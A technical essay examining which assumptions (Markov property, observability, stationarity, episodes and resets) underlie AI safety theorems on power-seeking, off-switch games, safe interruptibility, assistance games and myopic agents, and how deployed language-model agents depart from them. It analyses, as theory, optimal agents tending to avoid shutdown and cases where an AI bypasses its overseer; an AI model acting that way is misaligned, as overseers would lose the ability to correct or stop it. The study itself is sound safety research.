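# Markov, Full-Observability and Episode Assumptions in AI Safety Theorems, and Agents in Open-Ended Deployment

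## Decision processes, episodes and the agents now in use

Several of the best-known formal results in AI safety are theorems about decision processes, simplified mathematical worlds where an agent acts step by step and collects reward. Researchers have proved that, in such worlds, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, an assistant unsure of what a person wants has reason to leave its off switch working, and some learning algorithms do not learn to resist interruption. These worlds are small, usually with a fixed list of states and rules that don't change, and often someone in them can see everything. The language-model agents now in use work on live computer systems that they see only in part, may keep notes from one job to the next, and may have no last step. When an agent doesn't meet a theorem's conditions, the theorem is still true, but its proof no longer gives grounds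 to believe the conclusion about that agent, though the conclusion may still hold for other reasons. How much is lost depends on which condition fails and where the proof used it.

### A server as a Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward.

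In a simple example, an agent looks after one server. At the start of each hour the server is running, degraded (it answers, but slowly) or shut down, and the agent either waits or carries out a repair. The model includes an on-call engineer as part of the server's surroundings. If the server is degraded and the agent waits, there is a one-in-five chance that a spare machine is free to take over, in which case the engineer shuts the server down. The agent cannot turn it back on.

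| State now | Action | Next state, with probability | Reward for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Wait | Running 0.9, degraded 0.1 | 10 |
| Running | Repair | Running 1 | 0 |
| Degraded | Wait | Degraded 0.8, shut down 0.2 | 4 |
| Degraded | Repair | Running 1 | 0 |
| Shut down | Either | Shut down 1 | 0 |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the discounted return:

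$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return, which is the sum of the discounted rewards, is finite even when the interaction never stops. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent repairs the server whenever it is degraded. The value of a degraded server is then 0.9 times the value V of a running one, and V must satisfy V = 10 + 0.9(0.9V + 0.1 × 0.9V). This gives about 91.7 for a running server and 82.6 for a degraded one, compared with 59.4 and 14.3 respectively for an agent that always waits. The optimal policy is to wait while the server runs and repair it once it degrades.

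At γ = 0 the agent makes the opposite choice. It counts only the next reward, so the chapter calls it "myopic", and it leaves the degraded server alone because doing so earns 4 on the next step and the alternative earns 0. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.37. The server is the same in both cases, so a claim about what the agent will do in this world depends on the discount factor as well as the world.

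A partially observable MDP (POMDP) keeps the whole table and takes away the agent's view of its first column. It adds a set of observations, along with a probability for each observation in each state. The agent now has to act on its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Suppose the agent can tell when the server is shut down but otherwise sees only a latency monitor, which reads "slow" in 60 per cent of degraded hours and 20 per cent of running ones. It does not see the hourly reward, which would reveal the state. The server was running an hour ago and the agent waited, so the chance of degradation is 0.1 before any reading. One slow reading raises it to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 0.25. If the agent waits again and gets a second slow reading from a server that is still up, the chance rises to 0.55, which is high enough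 to make repairing better than waiting. The better action therefore depends on the history as well as the current reading, which is "slow" in both hours.

### Five assumptions that often travel together

Authors often write "we assume an MDP", which combines several assumptions. The server shows that these are separate, since each can fail while the others hold.

The Markov property requires that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must include everything from the past that affects the future. If a repair fails whenever another repair took place in the previous 24 hours, "degraded, repair" no longer has a single set of probabilities. This is true even though the agent and the engineer still see exactly which of the three conditions the server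 is in, and the rule never changes. Adding a count of hours since the last repair to the state would restore the Markov property but increase the number of states.

The agent's full observability fails in the version with the latency monitor, because the agent can't tell from any log of slow and normal readings whether the server is degraded. The repair limit is easy to confuse with this case because it can also be described as a POMDP, with the counter as the hidden part, but the agent can work out the counter exactly from its own log.

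Full observability for the overseer is a separate assumption, and people overlook it because the agent's MDP can be the same whether or not it holds. In the original version of the server example, the engineer sees the true state and shuts down a degraded server when a spare machine is free. Suppose instead that a spare is always free but she sees only a status light, which is red in one degraded hour out of five and green at all other times, and that she shuts the server down when the light is red and no repair is under way. Every entry in the server table stays the same, so the agent faces the same MDP and has the same optimal policy, but the engineer's decisions now reveal less. In the original version she knew a server was degraded when she left it on, whereas now she may have no idea that anything is wrong. Any argument in which the agent treats her restraint as informed consent therefore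 no longer holds, and nobody could discover this from the agent's transition probabilities. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) handles the problem by giving the human and the AI separate sets of observations, with a joint distribution that depends on the state. The paper points out that almost all earlier analysis of shutdown had the human observe everything.

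Stationarity means that the transition probabilities, the rewards and the human behaviour in the model stay the same over time. A new software release at the end of the month might raise the hourly chance of degradation from 0.1 to 0.3, which would lower the value of a running server from 91.7 to 78.7. Everyone would still see the state, and on any given date the next state would still depend only on the current state and action. But an agent that pooled its records from both months would estimate a rate that was correct in neither. A similar error would arise if the software stayed the same but the engineer became more tolerant of slow servers.

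An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite start and end, over which the agent's reward is summed. A reset returns the environment and the agent's memory to a fixed starting condition before the next episode. In the textbook account, each new episode begins independently of how the last one ended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) follows this pattern. Its test environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells that return to a starting configuration at the beginning of every episode, and each episode lasts at most 100 steps.

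Suppose the maintenance agent works daily shifts without discounting, and the engineer restores the server from a clean image every midnight. If the server is degraded with two hours left, repairing it earns 0 and then 10, which beats the expected 7.2 from waiting twice. With one hour left, waiting earns 4 and repairing earns nothing, so the agent waits. This does no harm if the server is restored at midnight. Without the restore, the next shift starts with a server that is degraded with probability 0.8 and shut down with probability 0.2, and if it is shut down, every later shift earns nothing. The agent's objective includes only rewards earned before midnight, so it leaves out these later losses.

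The reset involves restoring the server and clearing the agent's notes, and either step can fail without the other. If the engineer restores the server but leaves the notes in place, the agent's behaviour on Tuesday depends on its behaviour on Monday, even though the server's state does not.

### How language-model agents differ

Researchers who train language models to act have already given up the assumption of full observability. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) models older fine-tuning on human preferences as a degenerate MDP with full observation, and the training of agents as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses the simulated shopping site WebShop as its example. The observation is the current web page and the instruction. The model reads the history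 and issues a text command, such as a search or a click on the "buy" button. The site then returns a new page, a reward and a signal when the task is over.

In that formulation, the hidden state still obeys the Markov property, one fixed transition function governs the site, and a signal marks the end of the episode. Moving from an MDP to a POMDP therefore adds less realism than it may seem to.

A POMDP policy can use the entire history, but a language model has a limited context. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that can access only a bounded window of their past interaction. If the first slow reading has dropped out of that window, the maintenance agent cannot arrive at 0.55, however well it reasons. The same paper assigns reward to the completed trajectory, whereas an MDP assigns it to a single state and action. The Markov property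 may therefore fail for the reward even where it holds for the server.

Tool calls are the next difference. An agent with credentials for a live system can delete a log, place an order or change a password, and a midnight restore cannot undo those effects. Other people keep releasing software while the agent works, and other agents may be working on the same machines. When there are other agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety and security, says that the single-agent MDP is no longer sufficient and that the right model is a Markov game, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions together. The other agents can be treated as part of the environment, as the server table treats the engineer, but only while they behave in a constant way, which agents that learn do not.

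Persistent memory and long tasks both bear on the assumption that an agent resets between episodes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Always-On Agents* that language-model agents are usually built and tested as episodic systems, which discard what they learned when a task ends. They survey agents that keep it, such as a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions over several weeks, or a support agent that carries one case through many sessions. They define always-on agents by whether state persists, so an agent that wakes once a day and reads its stored notes counts, but one that runs without pause and wipes its state after each request does not. The state they consider includes things not normally called memory, such as cached credentials, lists of open commitments and workspaces shared between agents. Once stored state can license later behaviour, they write,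 "the single-episode safety argument no longer holds." This is a conceptual argument, and it does not establish how often stored state has led agents astray in practice. A single task that lasts for hours or days strains the episodic model less, because it may well end, but the software and people around the agent have time to change before it does.

### Which theorems use which assumptions

The main families of theorems have different sets of conditions, so the general complaint that "real agents are not MDPs" does little to establish which theorems apply to real agents.

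Power-seeking theorems come closest to the plain MDP. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assumes a finite set of states, a fixed transition function, and policies that choose actions based only on the current state. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The model has no overseer or resets. A terminal state is a state in which every action leads back to that same state, like "shut down" in the server table.

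The off-switch result hardly uses a decision process. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a one-round game in which a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot does not. If she is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she blocks the action only when it would do harm.

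In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) prove that the learning algorithm Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a related algorithm, Sarsa, can easily be made so. Leike and colleagues explain that what Q-learning learns does not depend on the policy that generated its data, so an operator can override some of its actions without distorting the result. The standard proof that Q-learning converges applies to a finite MDP with a visible state and constant probabilities, in which the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for ideal agents that are too demanding to compute. This result covers any deterministic computable environment, so it does not require the Markov property.

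Assistance games model the human as a player in the decision process. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the human and the robot both observe the world state and each other's actions, but only the human observes the "static reward parameters" that encode her preferences. Because those preferences are the only private information, the two-player problem reduces to a POMDP for a single decision-maker. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) also uses the human's full information to build a faster algorithm.

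The myopia result depends on episodes more than any of the others. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes BoMAI, an agent that maximises reward within one episode while it shares a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode and sets the episode's remaining rewards to zero, and the operator can leave only between episodes. BoMAI carries its experience from one episode to the next, because it needs that experience to learn that an open door means no more reward. An earlier paper on the same agent, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), proves that BoMAI has no outside ambitions in the limit, but offers only informal arguments about its behaviour before then.

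| Family | Markov property | Agent sees the state | Overseer sees the state | Stationarity | Episodes and resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Yes | Yes | No overseer in the model | Yes | No |
| Off-switch | Not at issue in one round | No, the action's worth is hidden | Yes | Not at issue in one round | A single round with nothing after it |
| Interruptibility, Q-learning | Yes | Yes | Not used | Yes | No reset, but states must keep recurring |
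| Interruptibility, ideal agents | No | No, the agent uses its history | Not used | One fixed law, which may depend on the past | No |
| Assistance | Yes | The world, but not the preferences | Yes | Yes, for preferences too | No |
| Myopia | No | No, the agent uses its history | Not used | One fixed law, which may depend on the past | Episodes yes, memory reset no |

On this reading, the popular objection that deployed agents never reset does not apply to the power-seeking theorems, whose proofs contain no reset, but it does challenge a central assumption of the guarantee for BoMAI. Several of the results also rest on idealisations that the five columns do not cover, such as optimal policies and a perfectly rational human, so an agent can meet the assumptions in all five columns without meeting these.

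For each theorem, the question is which step of the proof needs the assumption and what follows without it. Dropping the assumption can leave a weaker result that still holds, or leave the conclusion unproven. It can also make the conclusion false. For example, when Garber and colleagues let the human see only part of the situation, they found games in which the best joint policy has the AI bypass a perfectly rational human.

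## The Markov property and the cost of restoring it with a larger state

The Markov property is a condition on probabilities. For every sequence of states and actions that can occur,

$$P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Given the current state and action, earlier states and actions give no further information about the next state or reward. The equation does not involve observations, so it can hold even when nobody sees the state. The probabilities on the right can also vary with t, as they do when a new software release makes the server degrade more often, so the equation can hold where stationarity fails.

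Adding enough of the past to the state can always restore the Markov property. This is the standard reply to the common objection that safety theorems assume a Markov world, while in the real world the past keeps mattering. But the larger set of states is often infinite, or made up of states that never recur, and many proofs need a finite set of recurring states.

### How to enlarge the state

Suppose the next state depends only on the last k states and the actions taken in them. One can then treat that whole window as the state:

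$$x_t = (s_{t-k+1}, a_{t-k+1}, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$$

Each new window drops the oldest state and action and appends the newest. Only the new state is uncertain, and its probabilities depend only on the current window and action, so the windows form a Markov process. The blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, which its author has since superseded, lists the Markov assumption as relaxed because a k-step process can be converted this way into an equivalent Markov one. It still assumes that the environment is finite and fully observable.

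The conversion can require few extra states if someone knows which part of the past matters. For the 24-hour limit on repairs, a counter with 25 values, combined with the server's three conditions, gives 75 states. A general log with one yes-or-no entry for each of the last 24 hours, combined with the same three conditions, gives about 50 million.

A window of observations does not always restore the Markov property when the state is hidden. Suppose the agent knew that the server was running, then waited three hours and saw three readings from the latency monitor, the last two of them slow. The chance that the server is degraded is 0.62 if the first reading was normal and 0.78 if it was slow. One more slow reading brings these figures closer, to 0.82 and 0.91, but no fixed number of shared readings makes them equal. A window may be a good enough approximation in practice, but a theorem that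 assumes the exact Markov property then needs an error bound that its proof does not contain.

Using the whole history as the state avoids this problem. The next history is the current one plus an action and an observation, and its probability given the current history cannot depend on anything earlier, because the current history already includes it. If the reward depends on a hidden state, one can use the reward's expected value given the history and the action. This construction works for every process, even one whose rules change over time, because the length of the history gives the time step. The Markov property, when met this way, therefore excludes no process. If a theorem's conclusion is true in some worlds and false in others, another premise has to exclude the worlds where it is false.

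A belief state is a more compact choice. It is a probability distribution b over the hidden states, given the history so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}$$

T gives the transition probabilities, O gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the denominator is the total probability of observing o. The probability of each observation depends only on the current belief and action, and the new belief depends only on those and the observation. The belief therefore has the Markov property. With the latency monitor, the update from 0.25 to 0.55 is the same whatever earlier readings led to 0.25. But this calculation requires knowing T and O. If the agent does not know how reliable its monitor is, its belief must also cover the monitor's possible error rates.

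### What happens to finiteness and recurrence

| New state | When it gives the Markov property | Number of states | Can a state recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last k states and actions | Nothing older than k steps matters | Finite, but exponential in k | Yes |
| Whole history | Always | Infinite if the process has no end | Not within one run |
| Belief state | The agent has a correct model of the process | Infinite | Sometimes |

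With 10 possible observations and 5 actions, each step has 50 possible action-observation pairs, so there are 50^20, or about 10^34, histories of 20 steps. An agent that experienced a billion histories a second would need about 3 × 10^17 years to experience them all. With text observations and a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, a single message of seven pieces already has 10^35 possible values. The number of 20-step histories is still finite, so a theorem about finite MDPs does apply, but a guarantee about what happens after many visits to every state is irrelevant to any run that could take place.

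If the state is the whole history, no state occurs twice in a run, because each history is longer than the one before. The agent therefore can't make the repeated tries in each state that the convergence proof for Q-learning requires. Resets would help in principle, because if an operator wipes the agent's memory after every 20 steps, a history from one episode can occur again in another. They don't help if the agent keeps notes between episodes, since its history then continues from the earlier episodes.

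Adding the date to the state to deal with changing rules has a similar drawback. The server's transition probabilities before and after the release become parts of one fixed transition function, so the model is stationary again. But the agent will never return to a state dated last March. To use its records from March, it needs some assumption about how April resembles March, which the original stationarity assumption provided.

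Belief states are better in this respect, because a successful repair leaves the server running for certain and so returns the agent's belief to the same point each time. However, the agent's estimated chance of degradation can be any number between 0 and 1, so the set of beliefs is a continuum, and even a single starting belief may lead to infinitely many others. The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues rely on permuting a finite list of states to compare goals, and this does not carry over directly to a continuum. Putting a log of actions in the state also affects those theorems, because two routes to the same situation then lead to different states. This changes how the states compare in POWER (roughly, the average value an agent can get from a state over many possible goals).

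### How hard it is to plan with hidden states

The belief construction turns a POMDP into an MDP, but solving a POMDP is still very probably harder than solving an MDP whose state is visible. When the state is visible, a computer can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the model. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly visible. This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists think such problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved this. Even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while acting.

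A trained network has a fixed size, so one might look only for the best policy with a compact description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that, with this restriction, the problem for processes that run for a finite number of steps is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE and contains the NP-complete problems. Even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. An evaluator who has both the policy and the full model can therefore face a hard calculation.

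Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can always determine whether a POMDP with no time limit has a policy that does better than a given threshold. Their result covers total reward (discounted or not), average reward, and the task of avoiding certain states. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, it also covers processes in which the agent observes nothing.

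When rewards are discounted, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable value of a POMDP, although no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether that value exceeds an exact figure. In the server example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 10 units of reward an hour, everything after the first 44 hours adds less than 1 to the value of any policy. An algorithm could in principle search all behaviour up to that point and find the best value to within 1. Madani and colleagues extend their undecidability results to approximation problems, but those results do not rule out this kind of approximation in the discounted case. Brute force would be slow, since two actions and three possible readings an hour give about 10^34 histories of 44 hours.

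These results all concern the worst case, so they do not show that a particular deployed agent faces a hard problem. The latency monitor is an easy case because the agent has only one probability to track. The results matter most for theorems about optimal policies. Such a theorem may remain true when belief states replace ordinary ones, but it then describes an agent that solves a problem for which there is probably no efficient method. Answering the Markov objection this way therefore replaces one doubtful premise with another, that the agent can find an optimal policy.

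### Goals that depend on the past

A goal can depend on past actions even when the environment is Markov. Suppose an agent makes one backup in the day shift and one in the night shift, and stores each with provider 1 or provider 2. The operator wants the backups stored with different providers but does not mind which provider gets which. The shifts alternate whatever the agent does, so this is a stationary MDP with two visible states.

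Let D₁ and D₂ be the rewards for using each provider by day, and N₁ and N₂ the rewards at night. Starting from a day shift, a policy that always uses provider i by day and provider j at night has the value

$$V(i,j) = \frac{D_i + \gamma N_j}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The acceptable policies are (1,2) and (2,1). Adding their values gives

$$V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2)$$

because each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. No choice of rewards can achieve this.

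This is a version of a counterexample from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, in a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that always move in one direction better than all the others. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran the version for acceptable policies on randomly chosen sets in small environments, and in nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but random sets of policies in worlds with about four states are weak evidence of how often people's actual goals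 would be inexpressible.

In the backup example, the operator can add the last provider to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent switches. The agent then alternates, as intended. This does not contradict the theorem, because *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that the restriction applies to rewards that are Markov on the original state space. Abel and colleagues did not study rewards on whole histories, partly because the number of histories grows so quickly that learning from them may be impractical.

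How much this matters depends on what we need a reward function to do. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any stationary, deterministic policy is optimal for some Markov reward. But they argue that a reward should also rank all the imperfect policies correctly, because training seldom finds the best one. That seems the right standard for safety, where the difference between a mediocre policy and a dangerous one matters a good deal.

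By this standard, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only by adding them with fixed weights. It cannot express "reach a minimum safety score, then maximise throughput" except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy reaches the minimum. It cannot express ordinary aversion to risk either. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The two rewards therefore also rank gambles in the same order. If an agent prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, replacing its reward with another that ranks the outcomes in the same way will not make it prefer the certain 5.

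This result has an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where no two routes meet and the end points carry no reward. Histories up to a fixed length form such a tree, so putting the whole history in the state makes risk-averse goals expressible. Skalse and Abate do not think the exception helps much, because writing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the same reward would produce different behaviour in a different environment.

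They find that the reward needed for instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", similarly depends on the environment. For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. But no single reward works in all environments, and the list becomes wrong if a software release blocks a route back. Abel and colleagues prove a related result for fixed tasks. Two environments may each have a reward that expresses the task, even though no single reward expresses it in both.

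### Checking a proof

One can test how much a theorem relies on the Markov property by replacing every state in its proof with a history and checking which steps still work. The standard equation for optimal value, in which the agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, still holds after this replacement if rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1. A conclusion that follows from this equation alone therefore doesn't require the world to be Markov.

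Some proof steps require finitely many states. A proof might use the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best, which is positive if there are finitely many states and no ties. Among belief states, this gap can be zero. As the chance that the server is degraded rises from 0 to 1, the better action changes from waiting to repairing, and at some probability the two actions are equally good. Permuting a list of states, as in the power-seeking proofs, also requires finiteness, and the proof for Q-learning needs both finiteness and recurrence. Orseau and Armstrong's result for ideal agents and the guarantee for BoMAI already work with histories, so the objection does not affect them.

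The reward needs the same check. A theorem about most reward functions on the two shifts does not cover the operator's wish for different providers, because that wish cannot be written as a reward function on two states. Adding the last provider to the state makes this possible, but it also admits many other goals that the original theorem did not count. "Most" then refers to a different set of goals.

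## Power-seeking theorems for finite, fully observed processes

The power-seeking theorems depend especially heavily on what "most goals" means, because they compare goals by swapping rewards among a finite list of states. Turner and colleagues wrote them to clarify an old dispute. Some researchers had argued that an intelligent machine would gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, since both help with nearly any goal. Others replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. The theorems derive the tendency from the structure of the decision process, without assuming any such instincts.

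### From visit distributions to POWER

Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows a fixed policy π. Its visit distribution records how often it can expect to be in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}]$$

Here e_s is a list with a 1 for state s and 0 everywhere else. If r lists the reward of every state, the value of the policy is the sum over states of visits times reward. The transition probabilities determine F(s), the set of visit distributions the agent can produce from s, while the goal determines r. An optimal agent picks a member of F(s) with the highest value. In this sense, an agent with more options has a larger F(s).

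POWER is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well the agent could do from a state:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

V* is the optimal value. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the measure bounded as γ approaches 1.

The paper's running example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state, and the agent can go from the entrance to either of the other two. In the right room, it can stay in the upper or lower state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it can only move to the lower one. Shutdown is a terminal state, so an agent that shuts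 down collects that state's reward forever.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If shutdown has reward x, its value is x/(1−γ). Subtracting x leaves γx/(1−γ), and multiplying by the formula's fraction, (1−γ)/γ, gives x. The average of x is 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2.

Now put the agent in one of the two right-hand states, with reward x where it stands and y in the other. From the next step on it can have the larger of the two for good, so

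$$V^*=x+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max(x,y)$$

and POWER is the average of max(x, y). Both draws fall below z with probability z², so the larger one has density 2z, and its mean is the integral of 2z² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

The lower left state lies in between. If the upper state has the higher reward, the agent's best option is to alternate, which earns the higher reward only every other step. The lower left state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

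### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If every goal under consideration rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER of all. Turner and colleagues therefore look at orbits. The orbit of a reward function R contains every function that hands out the same rewards to the states in a different order, along with R itself. An inequality between two quantities f₁ and f₂ holds for most reward functions if, for every R,

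$$\big|\{R'\in \mathrm{orbit}(R): f_1(R')>f_2(R')\}\big|\;\ge\;\big|\{R'\in \mathrm{orbit}(R): f_1(R')<f_2(R')\}\big|$$

The paper states this for probability distributions over reward functions. A single known reward function is the special case in which one function has all the probability. The definition of "most" allows an even split, so it is weaker than the ordinary meaning. Each member of an orbit counts once, however unlikely a designer is to choose it.

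Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, in a state s. Let F_a be the visit distributions open to policies that take action a in s. F_a contains a copy of F_a′ if some way of swapping states in pairs, φ, turns every member of F_a′ into a member of F_a. In that case, for every γ from 0 to 1,

$$\mathbb{P}(a \text{ is optimal in } s)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}(a' \text{ is optimal in } s)$$

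provided that the agent can reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of them (or an equivalent action) in s. The expected POWER after a is also at least as high as after a′ for most distributions of bounded reward, provided that a′ cannot lead back to s.

In the example, the right room contains a copy of the left one. The proof that going right tends to be optimal takes a reward function R under which going left is strictly better, and swaps the reward of each left-hand state with that of its partner on the right. Write φR for the result. Then

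$$V_{\text{left}}(\varphi R)\;\le\;V_{\text{right}}(R)\;<\;V_{\text{left}}(R)\;\le\;V_{\text{right}}(\varphi R)$$

The middle inequality is the assumption that left was better. The outer two hold because every route through the left room has a mirror image on the right that collects the same rewards after the swap. So under φR, going right is strictly better than going left. The swap doesn't change the value of shutting down, so if going left was better than shutting down before, going right is better now. Two different reward functions can't both turn into the same φR, because a second swap recovers the original. Each reward function in an orbit that favors left is therefore matched with a different one that favors right, so at least as many favor right as left.

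An action that leads to more POWER need not be optimal for more goals. In another of the paper's examples, with independent uniform rewards and γ equal to 1, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The first is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for the other goals.

### Shutdown and average reward

Proposition 6.9 does not cover shutdown in the eight-state example. An agent that shuts down stays in one state from the next step on, whereas an agent that enters a room must first pass through the entrance, so no swap of states can turn one sequence of states into the other.

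Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking γ to 1, where only the average reward over an unending run matters and the entrance no longer counts. For each policy, a recurrent state distribution gives the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state:

$$d^{\pi,s}=\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\,f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

RSD(s) is the set of these distributions that the agent can bring about from s. Theorem 6.13 takes two subsets, D and D′. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the states that appear in D or D′ appear in no other distribution that is uniquely best for some goal. Then

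$$\mathbb{P}(D,\ \text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}(D',\ \text{average})$$

In words, at least as many reward functions in each orbit make it average-optimal to end up in D but not D′ as in D′ but not D. The proof applies the same swap to long-run shares of time instead of discounted visits. The condition about other distributions ensures that the swap leaves the agent's remaining alternatives unchanged.

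Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. Suppose that the agent can settle for good in state x, and could instead settle for good in state y. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{RSD}(s)\setminus\{e_x\},\ \text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}(\{e_x\},\ \text{average})$$

Here φ only has to swap x and y. If x was the best state to settle in before the swap, y is the best afterwards. A third state where the agent can settle makes the advantage strict in some orbits. Suppose there are three such states and no other long-run options, and their rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. Each state is then best with probability 1/3, so the agent avoids x with probability 2/3.

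The corollary concerns only where an agent ends up, so a robot that tends not to idle forever in the centre of a room may still cross it. This distinction doesn't matter for shutdown, because an agent can't leave a terminal state once it enters. In Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive and only one by running into the ghost beside him, so most reward functions on the game's states favour avoiding the ghost.

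The server example from the earlier sections shows how weak "most" can be. The agent can keep the server running for good, let it degrade now and then and repair it each time, or let it shut down. There are six ways to assign the rewards 2, 1 and 0 to the server's three conditions, and shutdown is the best long-run outcome in exactly three of them. With rewards of 12, 1 and 0, shutdown is best in only two of the six. The corollary is true for both sets of rewards.

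### Where the premises enter

The proof needs finitely many states because it counts the members of an orbit. If an orbit were infinite, "at least as many" would need a measure of the size of a set of goals, and different measures could give different answers.

The theorem requires reward to depend only on the state. In the original server table it also depends on the action, so the theorem does not cover the operator's reward function. Adding the last action to the state would include that function but, as with the backup providers, would change what "most" refers to.

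The agent's options depend on whether it can fully observe the state. Suppose the two right-hand states look alike to the agent and it has no memory. It can then always stay or always move, but it cannot move once and then stay. From either state it has the same options as from the lower left state, so its POWER falls from 2/3 to the left-hand value. The symmetry that favored the right room no longer holds. An agent with memory could count its moves, so it could still move once and then stay.

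Considering only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, keeps F(s) finite. This restriction doesn't lower the optimal value if the agent can see the state, but it can if the state is hidden, as in the version with identical rooms, because a policy that remembers the past may then do better.

Treating shutdown as a terminal state also lets its reward take any value, like the reward of every other state, and the swap depends on this. If a designer instead fixes the reward after shutdown at 0, the proof no longer applies, and whether the agent avoids shutdown depends on the signs of the other rewards. The agent avoids shutdown whatever its goal if they are all positive, and prefers to shut down at once if they are all negative.

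The assumption that the agent maximises average reward over an unending run has the largest effect. Suppose an agent can shut down immediately, or walk through a corridor of three rooms and then settle in either of two places. Every state has reward 1 except one, which has reward 0. At every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, shutting down is strictly better if the 0 is in a corridor room, walking on is better if the 0 is at shutdown, and the two are equal if it is anywhere else. Shutdown is therefore better in three cases and worse in one. Under average reward, the corridor rewards don't affect the result, so shutdown is better in no cases and worse in one.

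This orbit has unusually many ties. In the same environment, if all the rewards differ, some γ close enough to 1 gives the same results as average reward, though how close depends on the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous at γ = 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors near 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

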